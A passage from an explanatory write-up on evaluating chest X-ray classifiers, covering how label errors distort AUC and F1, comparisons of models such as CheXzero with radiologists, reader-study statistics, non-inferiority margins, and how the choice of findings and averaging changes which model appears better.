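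Across 100 repetitions, the model had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, while the annotators had an F1 of 0.58 against each other. Average kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the annotators.

A model can agree with each annotator more often than the annotators agree with each other, because its answers don't vary at random as theirs do. If two annotators each independently have a 70% chance of answering "yes" on an item, they agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. A model that always answers "yes" agrees with each of them 70% of the time.

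Agreement among the annotators was still a useful guide to the model's score, with a correlation of 0.48 across the repetitions. In further simulations, Richie and colleagues gave the annotators different thresholds for "yes", and the model still outperformed them under a broad range of conditions. It could fail to do so when the annotators relied on information it didn't have. A chest X-ray model could have the same problem if it received a shrunken copy of an image that the readers saw at full resolution.

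*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* disputes the importance of this result. It argues that any classifier has an expected accuracy of 60% when p is 0.6, and that a model could beat the annotators by chance because scores on 100 items nearly always fall between 50% and 70%. Chance could explain a single result, but not an average over 100 repetitions, where it would produce a gap this large less than once in 10²⁵ attempts.

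The 60% figure is right for someone whose answers vary as much as the readers' do. A model that always gives the answer most readers give would match a panel of five on 68% of such images. The paper's practical warning is still sound, because a coin toss scores 50% on these images, a typical reader 54% and the ideal predictor only 68%, so scores on them are weak evidence of who is more skilled.

### Beating readers without detecting more disease

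A model that predicts expert opinion perfectly can outscore every individual radiologist and still miss whatever most radiologists miss. Suppose an X-ray shows a faint pneumothorax that 60% of radiologists overlook. The model answers "absent", and so do most panels, so a radiologist who correctly answers "present" is usually marked wrong. Fytas and colleagues similarly warn that models that appear to outperform groups of radiologists may just have learned a particular labelling convention.

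Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, work out when a high score against human labels would prove that a model is more accurate than the average reader. They start with how often readers agree. If a reader is no less likely to be right when another reader is right, the rate at which the two agree is at least the product of their true accuracies. The average reader's accuracy therefore cannot exceed the square root of the average agreement rate over all pairs, including each reader paired with themselves.

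Two different members of the CheXpert panel agreed on cardiomegaly for 67% of images on average. Counting each member's perfect agreement with themselves raises the average to 74%, and the square root of 0.74 is 0.86. A model that matched the panel's labels on more than 86% of images would therefore seem to be more accurate than the average panel member.

But this conclusion also assumes that when the panel is wrong, the model is right at least half the time. The model in the pneumothorax example doesn't meet this assumption because it makes the same mistake as the panel. Vote counts alone can't show whether a real model does this too, so checking requires an independent source, such as CT.

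### How random label errors lower AUC

The limits so far concern agreement with experts. Measuring how well a model detects disease also requires knowing how label errors affect its score. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) gives a formula for AUC when the errors are random. The formula assumes that the chance of a wrong label is the same for every truly positive image and the same for every truly negative image, though the two chances may differ.

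A share α of the positive labels and a share β of the negative labels are wrong. AUC compares an image labelled positive with one labelled negative. Either label can be right or wrong, so each pair has four possible cases.

| Labelled positive, really | Labelled negative, really | Share of pairs | Chance the first image scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | (1 − α)(1 − β) | True AUC |
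| Positive | Positive | (1 − α)β | 0.5 |
| Negative | Negative | α(1 − β) | 0.5 |
| Negative | Positive | αβ | 1 − true AUC |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the rows gives:

measured AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β)/2

A true AUC of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and every higher value moves towards it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are truly positive, and the labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. They correctly mark 90 of the positives and wrongly mark 45 of the 900 negatives. So 45 of the 135 positive labels are wrong (α = 0.333), as are 10 of the 865 negative labels (β = 0.012). A model with a true AUC of 0.95 will have a measured AUC of:

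0.655 × 0.95 + 0.172 = 0.79

Even a perfect model would score only 0.83 against these labels, with a measured precision of 0.90, recall of 0.67 and F1 of 0.77.

The same labels do more damage when the finding is rare, because false positives make up more of the positive labels.

| True prevalence | Share of positive labels that are wrong | Measured AUC if the true AUC is 0.95 | Measured AUC of a perfect model |
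|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 33% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 85% | 0.57 | 0.58 |

When labels contain errors, AUC depends on prevalence. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows that the same is true of recall and specificity.

Random errors don't change which of two models has the higher expected AUC, but they shrink the measured difference. At 10% prevalence, two models with true AUCs of 0.95 and 0.90 would have measured AUCs about 0.03 apart instead of 0.05. A researcher who knows α and β can also estimate the true AUC by subtracting (α + β)/2 from the measured AUC and dividing the result by (1 − α − β).

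### When the formula fails

Label errors on chest X-rays are rarely random in this sense. Readers often miss a trace of fluid but seldom miss an effusion that fills half the chest. If the mislabelled images are borderline and the model also gives them middling scores, its AUC will usually fall by less than the formula predicts. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the theory to error rates that vary from item to item, but it needs additional assumptions about how they vary.

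The formula is most misleading when the model and the labels are wrong about the same images. In the example with 1,000 images, suppose the model scores the 45 mislabelled negatives like positives and the 10 missed positives like negatives, and its AUC against the labels is 0.95. Because 10% of the true positives score like negatives and 5% of the true negatives score like positives, its true AUC is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.075 = 0.88. These shared errors make the measured AUC higher than the true one, whereas random errors in the same labels would lower a true AUC of 0.95 to 0.79.

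Resnick and colleagues give a similar example for accuracy. If 90% of the labels are right, a model that is always right will score 90%. A model that is right only 80% of the time will get the same score if it repeats every error in the labels and makes an equal number of other errors.

Errors that only partly overlap can still inflate measured sensitivity. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference test detects only half of the patients with the disease and a new test has a true sensitivity of 80%. If the two tests err independently, the new test's measured sensitivity is also 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among diseased patients, it rises to 96%, because the reference test also misses most of the patients the new test misses.

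A chest X-ray model is likely to make some of the same errors as the panel, because it receives the same flat image and may have learned from reports by radiologists with similar training. It may share more of the panel's errors if it was chosen for doing well on labels from some of the same readers, as could have happened with CheXpert.

Formulas for correcting sensitivity and specificity have the same weakness. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested two of them in simulations. One worked well when the test and the reference erred independently, but neither was reliable when they erred together. Even with independent errors, the better one could produce impossible results, such as a sensitivity above 100%, when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%. The prevalence of consolidation in CheXpert's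 test set is 6%, which is below the 10% limit.

Their reanalysis of a study of cell samples from HIV patients shows how much the choice of correction can matter. One formula lowered the uncorrected sensitivity of 0.65 to 0.50, and the other raised it to 0.89.

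## Comparing a model with radiologists

An F1 of 0.6 might be poor, or it might match what most radiologists score. To find out, researchers ask radiologists to label the same X-rays as the model, then score both against one reference panel's labels.

Each reader's operating point goes on the same plot as the model's ROC curve. If the point lies below the curve, the model has a threshold at which it would find more of the positives than the reader without raising more false alarms.

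Radiologists being compared with a model should not see the model's output, the labels or each other's answers. The three radiologists in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) worked this way, and answered the same yes-or-no questions as the models. The researchers drew 100 positive images at random. They used a second set, chosen partly for the models' mistakes, only for a secondary analysis, because such a selection makes the models look worse than they are.

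The radiologists compared with the model must also be separate from the panel that sets the reference labels, as they were in CheXpert, because counting a radiologist's own vote can raise that radiologist's score considerably.

| Panel size | Average score of a panel member | Average score of an outside reader |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 74% |
| 5 | 81% | 77% |

Although all these readers are equally good, a model that reads exactly like an outside radiologist would seem 10 points worse than the members of a three-person panel when scored against that panel's labels.

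A team with no radiologists outside the panel can score each panel member against the others, as in the corrected estimate for cardiomegaly, but it should then score the model against the same reduced panels. If the team scores the model against all five votes and each reader against only four, the model's reference is more reliable, which tends to raise its score.

### The 2019 CheXpert result

Irvin and colleagues compared their model with the three test readers who were not on the panel. The model's AUC ranged from 0.85 for atelectasis to 0.97 for pleural effusion, and was at least 0.90 for the other three findings.

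| Finding | Model's curve compared with the three readers |
|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, oedema, pleural effusion | Above all three, but not above their majority vote |
| Consolidation | Above two of the three |
| Atelectasis | Below all three |

The majority vote held up better because pooling readers' answers usually raises their score.

The model also did well against the report-derived labels. On every condition except atelectasis, even the upper bound for those labels was on or below the model's curve.

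Irvin and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no significance test. About 80 of the 500 studies were positive for oedema, so a radiologist with a measured sensitivity of 0.60 could have a true sensitivity from about 0.49 to 0.71. Some of the radiologists' points may therefore lie below the curve by chance. The plot also favours the model slightly, because the curve includes every threshold, while each radiologist had to give one answer per image.

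### CheXzero

*Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images* (Tiu, Talius and colleagues, 2022) compared a model called CheXzero with the same three readers. CheXzero learned by matching 377,110 X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, to their reports. To test for atelectasis, for example, it compares how well the image matches the phrase "atelectasis" with how well it matches "no atelectasis".

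CheXzero's mean F1 over the five findings was 0.606 (95% confidence interval 0.571 to 0.638), compared with 0.619 (0.585 to 0.642) for the readers. Its mean MCC was 0.523 (0.486 to 0.561), compared with 0.530 (0.499 to 0.558) for the readers. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the table, a positive difference means CheXzero did better.

| Finding | Readers' F1 | CheXzero's F1 | Difference in F1 (95% interval) | Difference in MCC (95% interval) |
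|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.692 | 0.646 | −0.045 (−0.090 to −0.001) | −0.078 (−0.154 to 0.000) |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.678 | 0.743 | 0.065 (0.013 to 0.115) | 0.058 (−0.016 to 0.133) |
| Consolidation | 0.385 | 0.333 | −0.050 (−0.146 to 0.036) | 0.018 (−0.090 to 0.123) |
| Oedema | 0.583 | 0.602 | 0.018 (−0.053 to 0.086) | 0.015 (−0.070 to 0.099) |
| Pleural effusion | 0.737 | 0.704 | −0.034 (−0.078 to 0.008) | −0.040 (−0.096 to 0.013) |
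| Average | 0.619 | 0.606 | −0.009 (−0.038 to 0.018) | −0.005 (−0.043 to 0.034) |

CheXzero had a significantly higher F1 score than the radiologists on cardiomegaly and a significantly lower one on atelectasis. No difference in MCC was significant. On consolidation, CheXzero scored higher on one measure and the radiologists scored higher on the other.

Anyone quoting these results should watch for two slips in the paper:

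- A figure caption says that CheXzero's F1 was significantly higher on pleural effusion. The text and the table show that the significant win was on cardiomegaly, and that CheXzero was behind on effusion.
- The table gives the readers' MCC for effusion as 0.548, with the same interval as for atelectasis, apparently copied by mistake. CheXzero's score of 0.628 and the stated difference of −0.040 imply 0.668, which also brings the readers' average to the published 0.530. With the misprint, CheXzero appears to win by 0.08.

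A smaller discrepancy is that the readers' five F1 scores average 0.615, not 0.619. The stated difference of −0.009 fits 0.615.

CheXzero learned without labels, but Tiu and colleagues used the labels of CheXpert's validation set to tune it before the test. They averaged the outputs of the ten saved versions of the model that did best on that set, since the best single version had an average F1 of only 0.563. They also chose the threshold for each finding that gave the highest MCC on the validation set. Three of the five panel members had labelled that set, so CheXzero's thresholds were partly fitted to the panel's labelling habits. The comparison readers had no similar chance to learn the panel's criteria.

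### Thresholds and the average reader

Readers can look worse than an equally skilled model because their thresholds differ. Suppose 100 of 500 images are positive and three readers lie exactly on the model's ROC curve. They distinguish positives from negatives as well as the model does, but they differ in how readily they answer "present".

| | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
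| Strict reader | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Middle reader | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Lenient reader | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Average of the three | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Model, at the readers' average false-positive rate | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Model, at its best threshold for F1 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

The average reader appears to miss ten more positives than the model, although no individual reader is below the ROC curve. This is because the curve bulges upwards, so the average of several points on it falls below it. The model's F1 is also 0.07 higher because its threshold was well chosen. CheXzero's advantage on cardiomegaly was about this large. Threshold tuning may not have caused that advantage, but we can't rule that out from this comparison.

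Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, recommend fitting a summary ROC curve through the readers' points, as statisticians do when they combine studies of a diagnostic test. They applied this method to a comparison of a skin cancer model with 22 dermatologists. The dermatologists' average point was below the model's curve, which made the model look better. But the dermatologists' summary curve had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the model.

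*Human Versus Machine* (2021) also warns against averaging sensitivity and specificity, but it argues against representing radiologists by a curve at all. Radiologists work within a narrow range of thresholds that suits their patients, so there is little data for the rest of the curve. The paper instead compares individual operating points by their errors, weighted by how bad each type is. In the example above, if a missed finding is as bad as a false alarm, the strict and middle readers are almost level, with 59 and 58 errors, and the lenient reader has 130. If a miss is ten times as bad, the lenient reader does best, with a weighted total of 193, compared with 337 for the middle reader and 509 for the strict one.

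A summary curve based on only three readers, as in CheXpert, would be mostly guesswork. A better plot shows each reader's result as a separate point, alongside the model's result at a threshold chosen in advance. Giving the readers practice cases labelled by the panel would make the comparison fairer still.

### What "expert-level" can mean

Three radiologists are a very small sample of the profession. In *ReXVQA* (2025), three readers answered questions about 200 chest X-ray cases and scored 66%, 70% and 77%. If the first reader had been the only one, a model that scored 66% would have appeared to match radiologists, even though it would have been 11 points behind the third reader. The best model, MedGemma, scored 84%, higher than all three readers.

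The comparison also depends on the readers' experience. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* tested six groups of readers, whose AUCs without AI ranged from 0.61 to 0.91. The AI system had an AUC of 0.965 and was significantly better than every group except the best one.

Tiu and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the 500 test images but not the readers, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from having only three readers. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* reports that these readers' F1 scores on cardiomegaly had a standard deviation of 0.07. If they are a random sample of radiologists, their average has a standard error of about 0.07/√3 = 0.04. That alone would widen the interval around CheXzero's lead of 0.065 to between −0.01 and 0.14, and the lead would no longer be significant. Even this interval is probably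 too narrow, because three readers give only a rough estimate of how much radiologists vary.

A non-significant difference does not show that a model and radiologists perform equally well. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared CheXNeXt, a model trained on the NIH images, with nine radiologists. They reported "no difference" on ten of 14 findings and counted all ten as radiologist-level performance. One was fibrosis (scarring of the lung), on which the radiologists had an AUC of 0.897 and the model 0.806. The confidence interval for the difference (model minus radiologists) ran from −0.198 to 0.016, so the model could have been worse by almost 0.2. For pneumonia, the interval ran from −0.087 to 0.125.

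Rajpurkar and colleagues used 99.6% confidence intervals instead of 95% ones because they were testing 14 findings at once. The wider intervals guard against false claims that the model or the radiologists are better, but they also make a real difference easier to miss, as does a smaller test set. If expert-level performance only requires "no significant difference," a study with low statistical power can more easily support the claim.

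*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* also criticizes claims of expert-level performance based on similar overall scores, citing an F1 of 0.60 for a model and 0.62 for radiologists. Including disputed images in the overall score can hide a difference between the model and radiologists that is clear on images where the panel agreed.

There are good arguments for these comparisons. Neither the models nor the readers had patient history or earlier images, and Rajpurkar and colleagues argue that these restrictions probably lowered both sets of scores. The models sometimes had the harder task, as when CheXzero received images of 224 by 224 pixels while the readers saw them at full resolution. A comparison can also be useful without perfect labels. A reader study can show whether a model agrees with a panel of chest specialists as well as other radiologists do, which is what Rajpurkar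 and colleagues wanted to know. They also point out that billions of people have no access to a radiologist, so a model could be valuable without outperforming the best radiologists.

This defence supports calling a model "expert-level" only in the narrow sense that its labels match a panel's about as well as certain radiologists' labels do when all work from the image alone. It does not cover radiologists' normal work, in which they also decide which findings matter.

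### Multi-reader multi-case analysis

In a multi-reader multi-case study, several readers interpret many cases, usually the same ones, which lets researchers estimate how much the result depends on the readers and how much on the cases. These studies usually compare two ways of reading, such as with and without AI. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* recommends using readers typical of those in practice, and notes that researchers often leave at least a month between two readings of the same case so that readers don't remember it.

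Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe the standard analysis. It treats a reader's score as the sum of five parts:

- the overall average
- the effect of the method being tested
- the reader's general ability
- how well that method suits this particular reader
- error from the choice of cases, which readers of the same cases partly share

Adding more cases doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between radiologists. If radiologists' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of three radiologists has a standard error of at least about 0.03, even with a million images. When the same radiologists use both methods being compared, their general ability cancels out of the difference, but this doesn't happen when a model working alone is compared with radiologists, so the number of readers matters even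 more.

Hillis and Schartz used a study of two kinds of MRI scan to calculate how many cases a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC. It would need 170 cases with six readers and 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. The numbers would differ for chest X-rays, but adding images would still be a poor substitute for adding readers.

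The number of cases needed also depends on whether the conclusion is about only the readers in the study or about similar radiologists in general. With five readers, 126 cases are enough for the narrower conclusion and 213 for the broader one. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for the broader conclusion. With fewer, they advise researchers to treat the readers as fixed and limit their claims to those individuals. The CheXpert comparisons used three radiologists, so by this standard they can support claims only about those three.

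Allowing for variation between readers can change a published conclusion. CheXNet, an earlier model from the CheXNeXt team, reportedly had a significantly higher F1 for pneumonia than the average of four radiologists. When Oakden-Rayner and Palmer reanalysed the result, the radiologists' summary AUC was 0.73 (interval 0.66 to 0.83), and the model's AUC of 0.77 was well inside that interval. Their figures are approximate because they had to read the radiologists' scores off a published graph, but the evidence that the model was better looks weak.

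### Non-inferiority margins

A researcher who wants to show that a model is about as good as radiologists should decide in advance how much worse it could be and still be acceptable, which is called the non-inferiority margin. With a margin of 0.05, the model passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference in scores (model minus radiologists) is above −0.05.

Tiu and colleagues did not set a margin. If they had chosen 0.05, CheXzero would have passed on average F1, where the interval's lower end was −0.038. Among the individual findings, it would have passed only on cardiomegaly. These results would apply only to the three readers, and passing is weak evidence when the margin is chosen after seeing the scores.

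A model that is clearly worse than radiologists can pass a non-inferiority test if the margin is wide enough. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, a study of MRI scans, the AI system had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologists 0.95. The lower end of the interval for the difference was −0.078, which was within the margin of 0.1, so the system counted as non-inferior. It would have failed with a margin of 0.05.

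Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues applied a margin of 0.05 to lung cancer screening in Japan, where two doctors read each X-ray (*Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, 2026). They tested three AI models on 1,847 examinations that the double reading had flagged as possible cancer, using the more expert second reader as the reference standard. The first readers had detected 59.3% of the lesions. The models detected between 62.5% and 77.3%, and all three passed.

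The models also raised far more false alarms. On 5,784 normal examinations, they made 65 to 147 false marks per 1,000 examinations, compared with 2 for the first readers. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the normal group included only people whom the double reading had cleared. This excluded any examination in which the second reader agreed with the first reader's false alarm.

The doctors could also look at earlier X-rays when these were available, but the models could not, which makes the models' detection rates more impressive. However, the statistical test did not account for variation among the 13 first readers, so the result may not hold for other doctors.

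A margin on detection alone is also too easy to meet, since a model that marked every part of every image would detect every lesion. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* avoids this by using a margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity, set before the study began.

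## Choosing the findings and averaging over them

CheXzero's average F1 score nearly matches the radiologists'. Both averages cover five of CheXpert's 14 labels and weight them equally. Choosing other findings or averaging differently would have given different numbers, and such choices can change which of two models scores higher.

### From 14 labels to five

Irvin and colleagues chose atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion for their main evaluation because of their clinical importance and their prevalence in the 200 validation studies. They called these five the "competition tasks", and the CheXzero and KAD papers also reported averages over them.

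Prevalence matters because a score based on a handful of positive images is unstable. At the rates in the training reports, 200 studies would include about eight with a fracture and three with "pleural other", CheXpert's label for pleural abnormalities besides effusion. But the five findings leave out pneumothorax, which can be an emergency and was more common in those reports than consolidation, which is included (9% of studies against 7%). They also leave out "lung lesion", the label for a possible cancer, so a model could miss every pneumothorax and every tumour and still have a perfect average.

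The five findings also overlap. Heart failure often causes an enlarged heart, oedema and effusions in the same patient, so a model that recognises heart failure can do well on three of the five.

Developers also use these five findings to choose which versions of a model to keep. Irvin and colleagues kept the saved versions of their model with the highest average AUC over the five, and Tiu and colleagues chose the ten versions of CheXzero the same way. Neither team selected versions for performance on fractures or pneumothorax, so the average over the five may overstate how well these models do on other findings.

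### Agreement on each finding

The reliability of the labels also varies by finding. In *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, Abdalla and Fine (2023) simulated different reference panels from the individual answers of all eight CheXpert test readers. Agreement was above 90% for pneumothorax and support devices, but low for pneumonia and consolidation, where the majority label depended heavily on which radiologists were on the panel.

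Rarity inflates raw agreement, so the high figure means more for support devices, which the original panel marked on about half of the studies, than for pneumothorax, which is uncommon. Consolidation is also uncommon, so the low agreement on it is more worrying.

Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on a much larger scale in *CheXthought*. They asked 501 radiologists and trainees from 71 countries to talk through CheXpert images, then extracted findings from the transcripts and merged 59 of these findings into the 14 labels. The kappas below come from 22,712 images with at least two readings each.

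| Label | One of the five? | Positive in training reports | Fleiss' kappa in CheXthought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | No | 9% | 0.92 |
| Pleural effusion | Yes | 40% | 0.90 |
| Cardiomegaly | Yes | 12% | 0.89 |
| Support devices | No | 56% | 0.78 |
| Oedema | Yes | 26% | 0.71 |
| No finding | No | 9% | 0.71 |
| Fracture | No | 4% | 0.70 |
| Atelectasis | Yes | 16% | 0.69 |
| Consolidation | Yes | 7% | 0.61 |
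| Lung lesion | No | 4% | 0.60 |
| Lung opacity | No | 49% | 0.44 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | No | 5% | 0.36 |
| Pneumonia | No | 2% | 0.30 |
| Pleural other | No | 1% | 0.23 |

The five competition findings have an average kappa of 0.76, compared with 0.56 for the other nine labels. A benchmark limited to the five therefore leaves out most of the labels that readers agree on least.

The high kappas are probably inflated, because the readings were not fully independent. After about two minutes, the original radiology report became available in a side panel. Three quarters of the readings took at least two and a half minutes, so in most cases readers could consult the same report before they finished. For patients with several X-rays, readers had also seen the reports on the earlier ones.

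The members of CheXpert's own test panel did not have the reports, and they agreed with each other far less than the CheXthought readers did. On cardiomegaly, two panel members gave the same answer 67% of the time. Since 32% of all votes were positive, they would have agreed 56% of the time by chance. This gives a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.25, compared with 0.89 in CheXthought. Access to the reports may not explain the whole difference, since the images and the way of recording answers also differed. The CheXthought readers also did not simply copy the reports, as they mentioned only 55% of the pneumothoraces recorded in them.

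On a separate sample of 300 images, Sharma and colleagues report a disagreement rate of 37.6% for pneumothorax, the highest of the nine labels they list. This is hard to reconcile with the kappa of 0.92 for pneumothorax in the same paper. The low kappas are more informative, because if readers disagree about pneumonia even when they can look at the same report, a panel without reports is unlikely to agree more.

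Sharma and colleagues attribute the low agreement mainly to unclear definitions rather than rarity. Fractures are also rare, but they look distinctive, and their kappa was 0.70. "Pleural other" covers thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring, which readers tend to name separately. That explanation is incomplete, because merging the 59 findings should have put those terms back under one label.

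### Descriptive and interpretive labels

The Danish study by Li and colleagues is much smaller but gives a cleaner comparison, because its radiologists had neither reports nor clinical information. Between them they marked pneumothorax 53 times and infection 54 times, so the two labels were almost equally rare. Positive agreement was 0.53 for pneumothorax and 0.11 for infection. Random marking at that rate would have given about 0.09.

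Readers can see a pneumothorax on the image, but they have to infer infection from a pale area that could have other causes. When Li and colleagues grouped infection with the other types of infiltrate (a general term for a pale area within the lung), positive agreement rose to 0.50. Agreement would rise somewhat anyway, because readers mark a broader label more often. But even if no reader had used two of these labels on the same image, chance would produce positive agreement of only 0.29.

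*Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*, a Danish follow-up, found the same pattern when people labelled written reports. "Infiltrate" was among the labels they agreed on most often, but "pneumonia/infection" was not. The paper suggests that fewer, broader labels may be preferable.

Broader labels improve agreement only if the specific ones count towards them. In CheXthought, "lung opacity" had a kappa of 0.44, lower than consolidation or oedema, although both are kinds of opacity. A reader who marked consolidation was apparently not counted as marking lung opacity, whereas CheXpert's panel members marked both. Broad labels are also less useful to a doctor. The broadest Danish category, "decreased translucency" with all its subtypes, had a positive agreement of 0.84, but it means only that part of the lung looks too pale.

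### Different lists of labels

Abdalla and Fine also compared the label lists of CheXpert, the NIH's ChestX-ray14 dataset and a commercial classifier, and found less than 50% overlap. CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 have 14 labels each but share only seven: the five competition findings, pneumonia and pneumothorax. That is a third of the 21 different labels on the two lists.

Some of the other findings match only loosely. CheXpert has "lung lesion" where the NIH list has "mass" and "nodule", and CheXpert's "pleural other" includes the NIH's "pleural thickening". The NIH list adds emphysema, fibrosis and hernia but lacks CheXpert's fractures and support devices. An average over "all 14 findings" therefore measures something different in each dataset. All five competition findings appear on both lists, which is a practical reason to use them if their definitions match as well as their names.

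Abdalla and Fine recommend that dataset builders justify their choice of labels, consider tying them to a standard medical vocabulary, and publish measures of label noise.

### How the choice of findings can reverse a result

Tiu and colleagues compared CheXzero, which used no PadChest labels, with a version of CheXNet trained on them. The table gives the published AUCs for eight labels, with the four competition findings first.

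| Finding | CheXNet | CheXzero | CheXzero minus CheXNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.794 | 0.798 | +0.004 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.908 | 0.898 | −0.010 |
| Consolidation | 0.840 | 0.871 | +0.031 |
| Oedema | 0.939 | 0.961 | +0.022 |
| **Sum of these four** | **3.481** | **3.528** | **+0.047** |
| **Average of these four** | **0.870** | **0.882** | **+0.012** |
| Lesion | 0.707 | 0.651 | −0.056 |
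| Pneumonia | 0.806 | 0.789 | −0.017 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.873 | 0.766 | −0.107 |
| No finding | 0.871 | 0.755 | −0.116 |
| **Sum of all eight** | **6.738** | **6.489** | **−0.249** |
| **Average of all eight** | **0.842** | **0.811** | **−0.031** |

CheXNet has the higher average AUC across all eight labels, but CheXzero leads on the four competition findings. The fifth competition finding, pleural effusion, is missing from the comparison, but including it could not have changed CheXzero's lead. CheXzero's AUC for effusion on PadChest was 0.958, which brings its total for the five findings to 4.486. To match that total, CheXNet would have needed an effusion AUC of 1.005, which is above the maximum of 1.

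Someone who saw these results before choosing which findings to average could favour either model, though favouring CheXNet would be much easier. The eight labels give 255 possible selections, and CheXzero has the higher average in only 24 of them, none of which includes pneumothorax or "no finding".

"No finding" may be an unfair test of CheXzero. If Tiu and colleagues built the pair of phrases for this label in their usual way, the model had to compare "no finding" with "no no finding", which no radiologist would write. Without this label, CheXNet's lead over CheXzero shrinks from 0.031 to 0.019. Zhang and colleagues compared KAD with CheXNet on seven findings, presumably these eight without "no finding", and KAD was better on five. That result is not directly comparable with CheXzero's three out of eight.

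The results in the two columns may come from different sets of images. Tiu and colleagues appear to have taken CheXNet's results from an earlier study, and a model trained on PadChest has to be tested on images it wasn't trained on. CheXzero's results come from all 39,053 images in the physician-coded subset. Differences as small as 0.004 or 0.010 could easily come from the choice of images.

Neither average suits every purpose. A hospital that wants a model to find pneumothoraces should look at the pneumothorax row and ignore both averages. A researcher who needs one number should choose the list of findings before seeing any scores and publish the result for each finding alongside the average.

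### Rare findings

PadChest has 193 labels, many of them rare. Tiu and colleagues reported on 57 findings that had more than 50 cases and that a radiologist had rated as highly important. CheXzero's AUC was at least 0.70 on 38 of them, including six where it was at least 0.90, and below 0.70 on the other 19.

Requiring a minimum number of positive images for each finding is sensible. With 50 positive images, an AUC of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.87. With five, the measured AUC will be wrong by 0.1 or more about a third of the time, so a model can reach 0.90 on a very rare finding by luck.

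Zhang and colleagues set no such minimum when they counted KAD's results on 177 labels that were absent from its training data. KAD's AUC was at least 0.90 on 31 of them (18%) and at least 0.70 on 111 (63%). The shares for CheXzero are 11% and 67%. These percentages do not show which model is better, because KAD's list includes many rare findings and excludes 16 that were in the model's training data.

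### Which PadChest labels and images to use

A researcher can test a model on the subset of PadChest that physicians coded, which is about a quarter of the dataset, or on the whole dataset, where a neural network assigned the remaining labels. Suppose half of the network's positive labels for a rare finding are wrong at random, while the physicians' labels are all correct. Then 37.5% of all positive labels would be wrong. By the formula for random label errors, a model with an AUC of 0.90 on the physician-coded subset would score 0.75 on the whole dataset.

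The choice of views matters too. Many studies in the coded subset have more than one image, often a frontal and a side view, and each image has the labels of the whole study, as in CheXpert. Tiu and colleagues write that they trained CheXzero on the frontal image when a study had several, but their count of 377,110 training pairs equals the total number of images in MIMIC-CXR, including side views. If they did train only on frontal images, testing only on frontal images would probably raise CheXzero's score.

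Irvin and colleagues instead combined the views by scoring each image with their model and using the highest score for the study. This catches a finding that is clear on only one view, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If a model wrongly flags 10% of healthy images, independently for each view, it will flag 19% of healthy studies with two images.

Researchers who want to use CheXpert's labels on PadChest also have to decide which Spanish terms count toward each label. PadChest has 2,106 studies labeled with consolidation and another 5,531 labeled only with the broader "alveolar pattern". Suppose a model scores these two groups alike but separates both from all other studies with an AUC of 0.95. If only "consolidation" counts as positive, its AUC falls slightly, to 0.93, but its precision falls much more. Even with no other false alarms, only 28% of its positive calls would be right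 (2,106 out of 7,637).

Tiu and colleagues used PadChest's raw terms and thought that other labels might have improved CheXzero's results. Anyone who merges terms should decide on the mapping before running the model, preferably with a radiologist who knows how the Alicante reports use those terms.

### Simple and weighted averages

All the averages above are simple (macro) averages. A weighted average counts common findings more, usually in proportion to their number of positive cases.

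Weighting nearly erases CheXzero's lead on the four competition findings in PadChest. In the whole dataset, cardiomegaly has 10,527 positive studies, atelectasis 6,959, consolidation 2,106 and oedema 1,515. With these as weights, the averages are:

- CheXNet: (0.908 × 10,527 + 0.794 × 6,959 + 0.840 × 2,106 + 0.939 × 1,515) / 21,107 = 0.866
- CheXzero: (0.898 × 10,527 + 0.798 × 6,959 + 0.871 × 2,106 + 0.961 × 1,515) / 21,107 = 0.867

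The lead drops from 0.012 to 0.001 because cardiomegaly, the only one of the four findings on which CheXNet is better, now makes up half of the average.

On CheXpert, weighting the F1 scores by the number of positives raises the average from about 0.61 to 0.66 for both CheXzero and the radiologists. This increase is several times larger than the difference between them. Consolidation, on which both score lowest, counts for a fifth of the simple average but only 6% of the weighted one.

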